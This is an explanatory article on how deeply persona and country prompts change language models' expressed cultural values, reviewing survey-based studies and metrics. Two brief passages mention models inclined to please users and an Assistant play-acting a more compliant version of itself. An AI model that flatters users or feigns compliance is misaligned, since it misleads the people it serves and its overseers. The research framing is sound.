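# How deeply prompts change the cultural values of language models

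## What it would mean for a prompted value change to be deep

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these chatbots about marriage, work, money and caring for parents, and few replies to such questions are neutral between ways of life. To learn which values a model's answers express, researchers usually give it a questionnaire that social scientists wrote for people and compare its answers with national results. According to *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), such studies keep finding that the answers resemble those of the United States or other Western countries.

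An obvious remedy is cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country or culture. The person or group the model is told to speak as is called a persona. A one-line instruction is enough to change the model's answers, but the change may not extend much beyond survey questions. For example, a model told to answer as a person from Egypt might answer a questionnaire item on duty to parents much as many Egyptians would, but then advise a user who has quarrelled with his father exactly as it would have without the instruction.

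This research uses the word "culture" loosely. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined it. Most use a country or a language as a proxy for culture, which is workable as long as one remembers that a national average combines the views of people who disagree with each other.

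### What a prompt changes and what it leaves alone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred rounds. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the stored numbers that fix how it computes. While processing a text, the model also produces activations, which are intermediate numbers specific to that text.

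Training sets the model's weights in two phases. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of writing and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a program needs some model of what people believe and want, and how they talk, to continue a story or a forum thread well. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in the same vein, whether it is a sermon or a tirade. In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights again to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Fine-tuning means any further training that changes the weights.

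A prompt is text that the model processes before it writes, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In most chat products, the operator places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes an early form of it, in which a preamble sets the scene like a play script and sketches the chatbot's part, followed by some sample dialogue. A cultural instruction can appear in the system prompt or in the user's own message. In both cases it works by conditioning, in the probabilistic sense: the model computes which tokens are likely given that the instruction came first. In a new conversation without the instruction, the same weights give the same probabilities as before.

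Prompting and training clearly work by different mechanisms, but it is less clear that their effects differ. Marks and colleagues cite research in which system prompts and training data both shifted the same internal patterns for traits such as flattery. They take this as a sign that training, too, works partly by giving the model evidence about which character it is writing. If they are right, coming from a prompt does not by itself make a change shallow.

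### Three readings of "underlying"

People who doubt cultural prompting tend to say that it doesn't change the model's underlying dispositions. Whether this claim is trivially true, trivially false or worth investigating depends on what "underlying" means.

A deep change may mean a change in a model's default values, the ones its answers express when nobody has named a culture or persona. By that standard no prompt is ever deep, and no experiment is needed to show it, because prompting leaves the weights unchanged and the defaults return when the instruction is removed. Defaults still matter as the baseline for measuring a change, but they are hard to identify because any question put to a model is itself a prompt. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a procedure for drafting and refining survey prompts so that the answers reflect embedded values rather than compliance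 with the wording.

If the claim is about activations, it has the opposite problem. Any change to the text changes the activations, even moving a comma, so every prompt would count as deep. The claim becomes useful only when narrowed to the internal states that go on to shape answers, advice and choices. An instruction that mentions Egypt will surely leave a trace of Egypt inside the model, but it may or may not change those states.

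The reading that most users would care about falls between these. On this reading, a prompted value change is deep if it shows up in every task where the value ought to matter, for as long as the instruction is in force. We judge people in a similar way, calling a person honest if the honesty shows in tax returns and card games as well as in what the person says about honesty. Nothing in the way models work guarantees such breadth or rules it out.

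### The questionnaires

Three instruments supply most of the human data.

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has given a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, politics and other topics to representative national samples in almost 120 societies. Its founder, Ronald Inglehart, and Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values tracks how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society, and the axis from survival to self-expression values tracks how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

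Geert Hofstede, a Dutch scholar of organizations, developed his Values Survey Module from questionnaires he had given to IBM employees. The current version, *VSM 2013*, covers six dimensions of national culture, including individualism and "power distance", the degree to which less powerful people expect and accept that power is unequal. Each dimension has four questions. *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021) includes a dozen of them, such as how important security of employment would be in an ideal job and how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss.

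The psychologist Shalom Schwartz measures basic values such as tradition, security, achievement and self-direction. He divides them into ten, or more finely into nineteen. In most of his questionnaires, respondents read a short description of someone ("It is important to her never to annoy anyone") and mark how much that person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones far apart.

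These instruments were designed for people, and some of their problems remain when researchers use them on language models. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, Hofstede insisted that countries can be compared only with matched samples, meaning people alike in every measurable respect except nationality. He did not expect new populations to reproduce his published country scores, but he did expect them to reproduce the differences between countries. A model has no age, schooling or occupation to match on, so it is fairer to use his module to test whether a model's answers under one country's name differ from its answers under another's by about the right amount. The module is unreliable even for people. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of its six scales to nearly 23,000 respondents in 57 countries, and the four questions meant to measure one dimension were barely correlated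 across countries. If a model's answers on those scales look incoherent, the scales may be part of the reason.

Schwartz's circle allows a check that the other two do not. A prompt that raises the importance of tradition should also raise the neighbouring values, conformity and security, and lower the opposing ones, stimulation and hedonism. If only tradition rose, the model would have reproduced one stereotype without the relationships between values found in people.

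### Five tests of depth

The simplest test is the match with human data. Questionnaires use different answer scales, so researchers first convert each answer to a number from 0 to 1. The formula that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, use is the common one:

(answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5.

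An invented example shows the arithmetic, and every number in it is made up. Suppose the question is how much weight grown children should give to their parents' wishes when they choose a career, with 0 for none and 1 for decisive weight. Without any cultural instruction the model's answers average 0.3. In some country the people surveyed average 0.7, and that is the target. Told to answer as a person from that country, the model gives 0.6. The share of the gap that the prompt has closed is

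(0.6 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.75

or 75%. As a survey result that looks like a success. It says rather little about depth, because a model that had absorbed published survey reports in pretraining could produce the right figure the way a well-read foreigner could, as a piece of knowledge about other people. An average can also come out right for the wrong reason. If half the country stands at 0.5 and half at 0.9, a model that answers 0.7 every time has hit the mean and represented nobody.

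A second requirement is that answers stay stable when the wording changes but the meaning does not, such as when the options are listed in reverse or the prompt asks for a number instead of a phrase. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) accepts some movement, since people's answers also shift with the framing and order of questions, but holds that the same question should not get a drastically different answer because its layout changed. It makes sense to compare this movement with the size of the effect under study. Suppose that, in the invented case, reversing the options lowers the prompted answer from 0.6 to 0.4 and leaves the default at 0.3. The apparent cultural shift falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so two-thirds of it depended on the order of the options.

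Carry-over is the extent to which a shift seen in one kind of task appears in another while the same instruction is in force. It separates stated values, the ones a model expresses when someone asks about them directly, from enacted values, which show in its choices, advice or replies when nobody has asked. In the invented example, researchers keep the instruction in place and give the model letters from users who have to choose between a job abroad and their parents' wish that they stay. Raters score the advice on the same scale, and it averages 0.35:

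(0.35 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.125

The prompt closed 75% of the gap on the questionnaire but only 12.5% of the gap in the advice. Someone who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that the model had adopted the country's outlook, even though a user asking for advice about a real problem would hardly notice a difference.

That calculation assumes that unprompted advice would also have scored 0.3 and that 0.7 is the right target for advice. A real study would have to justify both assumptions. The second is doubtful, since people who tell an interviewer that parents' wishes should weigh heavily may advise a friend more leniently. Where nobody has measured how people in a country give advice, it is safer to compare the two shifts with each other. Here the advice shifted by 0.05 and the survey answers by 0.30, so a sixth of the survey shift carried over. That would be a poor result,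 although nobody should expect the whole shift to carry over. Schwartz conceives of basic values as holding across situations, which is why his questionnaires name no setting, but he allows that people's priorities at work or at home may vary around their general ones.

The narrowed question about activations requires evidence of internal change. Prompted and unprompted activations always differ, so a difference alone is not enough. Better evidence would be an internal pattern that appears under the instruction in several kinds of task and changes the answers when researchers strengthen or suppress it. This kind of work came late to the study of culture in language models. In their 2024 review, Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of culture that examined a model's internals; nearly all the studies varied the input and recorded the output.

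Persistence, finally, concerns whether a persona lasts when a user argues with it or talks at length about other things. Shanahan and colleagues describe how the second can change a character: the initial description is necessarily brief, and the conversation extends or overwrites it, sometimes producing a character the designers never intended. A persona that gives way to an objection may have had no deep effect on the model. But post-training can also make models inclined to please users, and the default values might have given way just as fast. A fair comparison therefore puts the persona and the default values under the same pressure. A deep change need not withstand every objection, since people with deep convictions can sometimes be persuaded to change their minds.

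A prompted change can pass some of these tests and fail others. A crude national caricature could be stable and carry over into every task while matching nobody in the country. Carry-over should count most in judging depth, because it is closest to what a user of a customized model receives. The match with survey data should count least, though it is by far the easiest to obtain.

### Three views of what lies behind the answers

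Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot plays roles and has no values of its own beneath them. The model continues a script, and when the script opens by describing a character, the most likely continuation is what such a character would say. They think it is a mistake to look for a real speaker behind the role, because it is "role-play all the way down". Beliefs and preferences belong to the characters, as they do in fiction.

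The model also doesn't settle on one character in advance. They compare it with a player of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may reveal a different object that fits equally well. By the same reasoning, a model told to answer as a person from Egypt never picks a particular Egyptian. It keeps a range of possible ones open, and each answer narrows the range.

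On this account it makes no sense to contrast a persona's pretended values with the model's real ones, since the polite assistant that answers by default is also a role. Carry-over still matters, because advice that somebody follows has real effects whichever role the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues stress that the same is true of a system with access to email or a bank account. Their argument concerns base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the role-play picture, so it may not fully apply to the chatbots that people consult, which have all been through post-training.

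In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Formally, pretraining produces a distribution over personas, and each training example raises the weight of hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted the reply and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further, and Marks and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context. They speak of the Assistant's values, much as a critic speaks of Hamlet's, but hold that it may be a mistake to attribute values to the network that produces the Assistant.

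On this picture, a cultural prompt could work in two ways. It may select a different persona, whose values then govern its advice as well as its survey answers. Or the Assistant may remain in place and imitate an Egyptian respondent, in which case its own values will return in any task that does not look like part of the imitation. The invented scores, 0.6 on the questionnaire and 0.35 in the advice, would fit imitation better. Marks and colleagues allow for this kind of layering, and discuss one case in which the usual Assistant can be seen as play-acting a more compliant version of itself. They also say they are unsure how completely their model accounts for what AI assistants do.

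A more sceptical view is that survey answers are too unstable to reveal any values, whether a persona's or the model's. If a model's answer to a question about religion depends on whether "very important" is listed first or last, the answer reflects no value that a prompt could change. The main argument for this view comes from Khan and colleagues, who say that survey studies of models rely on three assumptions: that alignment with a culture is a property of the model rather than an artifact of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They report that all three assumptions failed, and that trivial changes of format often moved answers further than countries differ. Their own conclusion is narrower than the sceptic's, since they ask only for systematic checks of robustness before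 anyone trusts such an evaluation. A model could still have steady tendencies that multiple-choice questions measure badly.

Suppose a prompted shift survived rewording, appeared in advice and choices as well as in survey answers, and held up under argument. The sceptical view would then be wrong about that model. The role-play view could still be right, because a part played thoroughly enough looks the same from outside as a real change. Under the persona selection model, the prompt might have selected a new persona, or the Assistant might be doing a very good impression of one. Behaviour alone could hardly settle which, and that is the main reason to look at activations.

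## Placing GPT models on the world map of cultural values

The easiest way to test a prompted value change is to compare the model's answers with human data, and researchers largely follow one study's method for doing this. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024), the questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map. They first named no country, then asked the models to answer as people from each of 107 countries and territories. The published version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, and later studies have reused its procedure, including its weak points.

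### How ten answers become a point

The map is based on ten survey questions about how happy respondents are, whether they think most people can be trusted, whether they think more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how justifiable they consider homosexuality and abortion, how proud they are of their nationality, which aims they think their country should put first, and which qualities they think children should learn at home. The human answers come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Tao and colleagues used nearly 394,000 sets of answers from the 2005 to 2022 waves. Egypt is missing from their map because at least one of the ten questions has no valid Egyptian answers.

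For the default values, the system prompt was "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", and the model had to reply with only a score or option. Nine other versions used phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen" instead. The cultural prompt added a country of birth and residence, such as "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". The researchers tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try the rest.

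Turning the answers into a point takes three steps. The first is to standardize each answer by subtracting the mean of the human answers and dividing by their standard deviation. If people averaged 7 on the importance of God with a standard deviation of 3 (invented figures), a model that answered 1 would score (1 − 7) / 3 = −2. The second step uses principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of answers on which respondents differ most. It supplies two sets of ten weights, and multiplying the standardized answers by each set and adding up gives two scores, PC1 and PC2. The third step rescales them to fit the published map:

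x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more self-expression and a higher y means more secular values. The researchers averaged the points from the ten wordings and measured the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance to the country:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

A model at a distance of 0 from a country would be at the same point on the map as the country's people. Its answers to the ten questions could still differ from theirs, because the two scores capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers.

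### Defaults and the effect of naming a country

When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (distance 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). The other models were also closest to Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries and farthest from African and Islamic countries. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no trend from older to newer models. Tao and colleagues suggest English prompts, skewed training text and the values of American developers as possible causes.

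Naming the country brought the average down for every model:

| Model | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The prompt reduced GPT-4o's average distance by about 35%, to 1.57, which is roughly the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. The last column is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since GPT-3 moved closer to four in five countries but by only 0.28 on average. The method worked best for Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

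### Why the Finnish result matters

For Finland, by contrast, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from the national average by default and 2.43 from it when the prompt placed the respondent in Finland. The instruction must therefore have moved the answers by at least 2.23 units, although a move of 0.20 would have been enough to match the average. The distance grew by similar amounts for Luxembourg (0.59 to 2.72), Andorra (0.21 to 2.26) and Switzerland (0.45 to 2.48).

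GPT-4o's default answers already matched Finland's, so if a cultural prompt corrected the model's Western default towards the named country, naming Finland should have changed almost nothing. Instead, GPT-4o's answers were closer to typical Finnish survey answers when the prompt did not mention Finland. The model seems to have generated a Finnish persona from its associations with Finland, regardless of its default answers. On that reading, the default match was a coincidence and did not carry over to the persona.

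Some of this follows from the starting distances. A country that starts 0.20 away can move at most 0.20 closer but can move much further away. If prompted answers miss by about 1.57 whatever the country, nearly every country close to the default will end up further away, and Finland's 2.43 is large but not extreme. Taiwan is harder to explain this way, because it started at about the average distance, 2.40, and ended at 3.94.

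### Newer models and Hofstede's questionnaire

OpenAI has long since replaced these models. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested cultural prompting on eight models, most of them newer, using Hofstede's module instead of the map. Each model completed the questionnaire 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named, with randomness set to its maximum. Luther and Brown computed scores on Hofstede's six dimensions from the mean answers, then added up the absolute differences between each model's scores and the country's published scores. A total of 90 for one country means an average difference of 15 points per dimension. These totals can't be compared with distances on the map, which use an unrelated scale.

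Summed over the six countries, the totals were:

| Model | No country named | Country named | Change from the unprompted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 710.48 | 668.39 | −5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037.01 | 792.42 | −23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,010.67 | 896.37 | −11.3% |
| Mistral Large | 1,234.15 | 931.33 | −24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699.03 | 961.95 | +37.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,014.61 | 978.25 | −3.6% |
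| GPT-5 | 1,173.81 | 1,005.85 | −14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,214.70 | 1,049.50 | −13.6% |

Luther and Brown's percentages for models differ from these because they divide by the prompted total, which turns DeepSeek-V3.1's 23.6% into 30.87%. For countries, they divide by the unprompted total, so their model and country percentages cannot be compared.

The total distance across all models and countries fell by 10%, from about 8,094 to 7,284. Of the 48 pairs of model and country, 31 moved closer and 17 moved apart. Llama 3.1 moved further from every country except the United States. It also had the lowest total to begin with, so, like GPT-4o on Finland, it had more room to get worse. Its distance from Iran's scores rose from 67.6 by default to 136.4 when it answered as an Iranian.

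When prompted to answer as people from each country, the eight models together moved closer to the United States (their combined distance fell from 1,027.74 to 892.13), India (1,275.93 to 991.45), Japan (1,675.41 to 1,355.34) and China (1,676.56 to 1,387.84). They moved slightly away from Iran (1,128.68 to 1,168.59) and clearly away from France (1,310.12 to 1,488.70). Every model that answered as a French person landed closer to the United States than to France. Their combined distance from the United States was 909.13 with the French prompt, barely more than the 892.13 with the American prompt, so the French prompt seems to have drawn out little more than generally Western values.

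The United States is a similar case to Finland. DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the United States best of all by default, at a distance of 52.13, but naming the country in the prompt raised the distance to 98.31. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a smaller study of six models, found that an American prompt in English raised their combined distance from the United States from 654.75 to 682.25. Luther and Brown attribute this to most of the models already matching the United States closely, which left little room for improvement.

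The smaller changes deserve little weight. Ten of the 24 questions got nearly the same mean answer from every model under every prompt, and one or two questions account for most of the variation on each dimension. Before comparing the models' scores with the published country scores, Luther and Brown shifted each dimension by a constant to centre the models' scores on 50. A different constant would give different totals, and Hofstede expected only the differences between countries to reappear in new samples. Luther and Brown also reworded many questions to ask about "the average person" instead of the respondent, which makes the task more like a forecasting prompt.

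The French pattern depends less on the choice of constant, because it also appears in the differences between one model's personas. GPT-5 scored 88.15 on individualism when answering as an American and 92.35 as a French person, but between −4.25 and 13.25 as a Japanese, Chinese, Indian or Iranian person.

### Replications from 2026

The average effect has held up well. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the map study on five models with public weights, using a prefix as short as "You are a citizen of" plus the country. The mean distance fell for all five. The larger GPT-OSS model had the largest absolute drop, from 3.153 to 1.778, and Llama 3.3 had the largest proportional drop, from 2.217 to 0.973. Llama 3.3 also ended up closest to the countries named, although Llama 3.1 had lost the most on Hofstede's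 module. The two Llama models differ in size and version, but the contrast is still a reason not to call a model good or bad at cultural prompting based on one questionnaire.

They then had software rewrite the instruction many times and keep the versions that reduced the distance. On countries not used in this search, the best version cut Llama 4's distance from 2.006 to 0.818, while the plain sentence still worked best for Llama 3.3. Much of the error that Tao and colleagues found may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than from what the model knows about the country.

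*Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same five models 234 occupations in place of countries. The models gave more secular answers as auditors than as dancers, but occupations, unlike nationalities, did not move the answers out of a broadly Western part of the map.

The best evidence on recent commercial models comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which placed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash on a version of the map with a smaller scale. With no country named, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 from the 40 countries on average. The centre of the map would have been a better guess, since the average country is 0.40 from it. Naming the country cut the models' average distance to between 0.153 and 0.238, a reduction of 61% to 71%. GPT-4o's reduction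 was only 35%, but the newer models' task was easier in one respect, because Daryani and colleagues asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option, while Tao and colleagues asked for a single answer. Taiwan was again among the worst cases, along with Thailand, South Korea and Japan.

Later testing also supports the default positions, though less precisely. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models with prompts that named no country. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten, four of them Chinese, all landed in the self-expression half of the map. But changing the tone of the system prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units and another by only 0.11. Tone alone can therefore move a sensitive model as much as the word "Finland" moved GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues averaged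 over ten wordings, all in the same neutral tone.

### Is the evoked country exaggerated?

One explanation for the Finland result is that the prompt makes the model answer like a caricature of a Finn, more secular and more liberal than real Finns are. The distance alone cannot confirm this, because an answer 2.43 from Finland could be too secular and liberal or too close to the middle of the map.

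Daryani and colleagues found no general tendency for models to exaggerate the differences between countries. They compared how far apart countries lie in the answers of four models and in the surveys, on two axes. The models' spread was too narrow in three of the eight cases and significantly too wide in none. Claude Opus 4.8 showed only 65% of the real spread between traditional and secular countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also reports too little variation between societies in judgments of how appropriate everyday behaviour is, for all four models under all three versions of the prompt. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) placed Gemma 4 on the map and found that its answers moved towards the named country but stopped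 short of it. The answers also varied far less than those of real people there.

Exaggeration, then, fails as a general explanation, but it may still hold for particular models. Luther and Brown concluded that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had moved too far, because their scores ranged over more than 70 points per dimension while Mistral Large's ranged over 34. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered as an American, its power distance score dropped from 40.1 to 25.6, below the American score.

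The answer format alone can also exaggerate a country's values. Suppose 60% of a country's people say that most people can be trusted. A model that has to choose one option, and chooses the more common one, will be scored as if everyone in the country had given that answer. GPT-4o answered this way, at a setting that makes it pick its most likely reply. Even a model with perfect information about Finns' answers could therefore have missed their average. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested, by contrast, could answer 60%.

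Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gives a simpler explanation, that the country's name brings up one fixed expectation about its people. Wang had two small models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 European countries. When the prompt gave only sex, age and year of birth, the models' country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding education, income, politics and other details brought no consistent gain. The expectation could come from survey results the model has learned or from what people commonly say about the country, and Wang notes that agreement with national averages does not show which. The expectation was also not very accurate, since averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries came closer to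 a country's real figures than either model did.

These measurements cover only how a model answers a questionnaire. Eren, Cook and colleagues caution that a shorter distance on the map need not mean culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing, long conversations or decision support. Tao and colleagues had already explained that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with some of their conduct, but a language model may arrive at its answers in a very different way, so the same answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday use.

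## Answering for a user, speaking as a person, and predicting an answer

A prompt can bring in a country in several ways. A user may mention being from Egypt, an operator may tell the model to answer as an Egyptian, or a researcher may ask how an Egyptian would answer. Tao and colleagues used the second kind of prompt, and other researchers have used the third for much the same purpose. But holding a value is different from knowing that other people hold it, and comparing the prompts might show which of the two a persona involves.

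Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared four ways of framing 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash across 13 countries and seven languages. The language-only framing was just the question, in a language of the country. The other three put a sentence before the question: "I am from Egypt" for the user's country, "Answer as if you are from Egypt" for the persona, and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" for the forecast. They compared the models' answers with those of people the survey had interviewed in the same language and country.

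### Distance moved and distance gained

Let B be the model's answer to the English question with no country named, R its answer under one of the framings, and H the distribution of people's answers. If d is a distance between 0 and 1, the two measures are

shift magnitude = d(R, B)

directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

The first measures how far the answer moved, and the second measures how much closer it came to the people's answers. A negative alignment means the answer moved further from theirs. For ordered options, d is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For unordered options, d is the share of answers that would have to change.

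Take an invented question: should grown children consult their parents before changing jobs? The options are never (0), sometimes (0.5) and always (1), and in some country 20%, 50% and 30% of people choose them. By default the model answers "never". Because it gives a single answer, its distance from the people is the average distance between that answer and theirs:

d(B, H) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.55

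With the country named, it answers "sometimes":

d(R, H) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The shift is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. If the model had answered "always", the shift would have been 1 but the alignment only 0.10, because that answer overshoots most of the population. "Sometimes" is the best answer, but it still leaves a gap of 0.25 because people disagree and one answer can't match them all.

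### What the framings did

The table gives the average directional alignment, with the shift magnitude in brackets.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 (0.137) | 0.007 (0.166) | 0.031 (0.193) | 0.073 (0.261) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 (0.105) | 0.018 (0.150) | 0.019 (0.192) | 0.019 (0.209) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 (0.128) | 0.038 (0.168) | 0.059 (0.216) | 0.075 (0.238) |
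| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 (0.128) | −0.007 (0.169) | 0.020 (0.216) | 0.034 (0.255) |

In every model, the shift grew from the first framing (answering for a user) to the last (forecasting an answer). Forecasting closed about a fifth of GPT-5.4's default gap, from 0.343 to 0.270, which was more than twice the gain from the persona. Claude's answers also moved further under forecasting than when the prompt gave the user's country, but the extra movement brought them no closer to people's answers. All three of its country framings scored between 0.018 and 0.019.

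Asking the model to predict an answer scored higher than asking it to speak as a person in all 13 country slices for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. It scored higher in only 7 for Claude, about what chance would give. The low scores when a user mentions a home country need not count as failures, because the user has not asked for an answer fitted to that country.

Refusals make Gemini's figures harder to interpret. It gave usable answers to 79.0% of the questions under forecasting and 86.1% under the persona, while GPT-5.4 answered about 97% under both. Their forecasting scores, 0.075 for Gemini and 0.073 for GPT-5.4, therefore come from different sets of questions. Counting each missing answer as no gain would lower Gemini's forecasting score to about 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.071. It would also roughly halve the gap between Gemini's forecasting and persona scores. This adjustment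 may be too harsh, since Gemini refused most often in Arabic, where the forecasts it did give scored well above its average.

Every prompt, even the forecasting one, included an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if the model was unsure. This could have pulled forecasts back towards the default. If so, the advantage of forecasting is larger than it appears in the table.

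The gains were concentrated in a few topics. When predicting answers, GPT-5.4 had an alignment of 0.187 on religion and science and 0.111 on work and economic fairness. Alignment on questions about God, and about freedom against security, was among the most improved. It improved little or got worse on questions about trust in institutions, the fairness of elections and accountability for corruption. GPT-5.4 predicted far too much institutional trust for India and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report.

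Forecasting worked best for Jordan in three of the models, and poorly for Britain, Canada and the United States in all four. Qwen's forecasts for those three countries were further from people's answers than its default answers were. When a model's defaults are already close to a country's answers, as with Finland on the map of cultural values, there is little room for improvement. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small differences.

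### What a forecast draws on

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues gave an Anthropic chatbot 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When given a forecasting prompt, which asked how someone from a named country would respond, its answers became most similar to that country's.

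Results on single questions were less impressive. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, the probability rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, so the model went from 30 points too low to 43 points too high. Its explanation cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

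The Turkish example is a different kind of failure. The model predicted that most Turks would let the government prevent calls for violent protest, and 57% of Turkish respondents did take that view. But one of the reasons it gave was that deference to authority is still common in Turkey. A multiple-choice test would mark the answer correct without revealing this stereotype. Durmus and colleagues suspect that the model had learned superficial associations between countries and values, perhaps because its training data contained little text specific to each country.

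Personas may rely on the same sort of material. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compares GPT-4's answers when prompted to take on an identity with answers from members of that group and with outsiders' imitations of them. In many cases, GPT-4's answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers. The paper proposes that this happens because a label such as "the Asian person" appears more often in writing about a group than in writing by its members. A model told to speak as a member could then repeat what others say about the group.

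### Is a persona answer a weaker forecast?

The alignment scores alone cannot support the inference that a persona answer is a weaker forecast about other people, with no value adopted, because the measure favours forecasters over real people. In the invented country, a forecaster who answers "sometimes" scores 0.30. An inhabitant picked at random would be, on average, 0.37 from the population (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.45) and would score only 0.18. A persona that answered exactly like a real inhabitant would therefore score lower than a good forecast, however sincerely that inhabitant held the view.

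The shifts from the default are more informative. Random inhabitants would differ from the model's default by 0.55 on average, the same as the default's distance from the population. These two distances are equal whenever the default is a single answer. GPT-5.4's default was 0.344 from the people surveyed, but its persona answers shifted only 0.193, and some of that shift came from translation. The other three models' personas also shifted too little, so none of the models' personas behaved like a sample of real respondents. However, a model that kept giving each country's most common answer could also produce small shifts, because that answer is often already the default.

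*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared two kinds of survey answers from three models with public weights. The models were told to respond as a typical member of a national group, and were also asked to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option. On about 37% of World Values Survey questions, the option a model was most likely to choose as a group member differed from the option it gave the highest percentage. If the models simply based their persona answers on their forecasts, the two should nearly always match.

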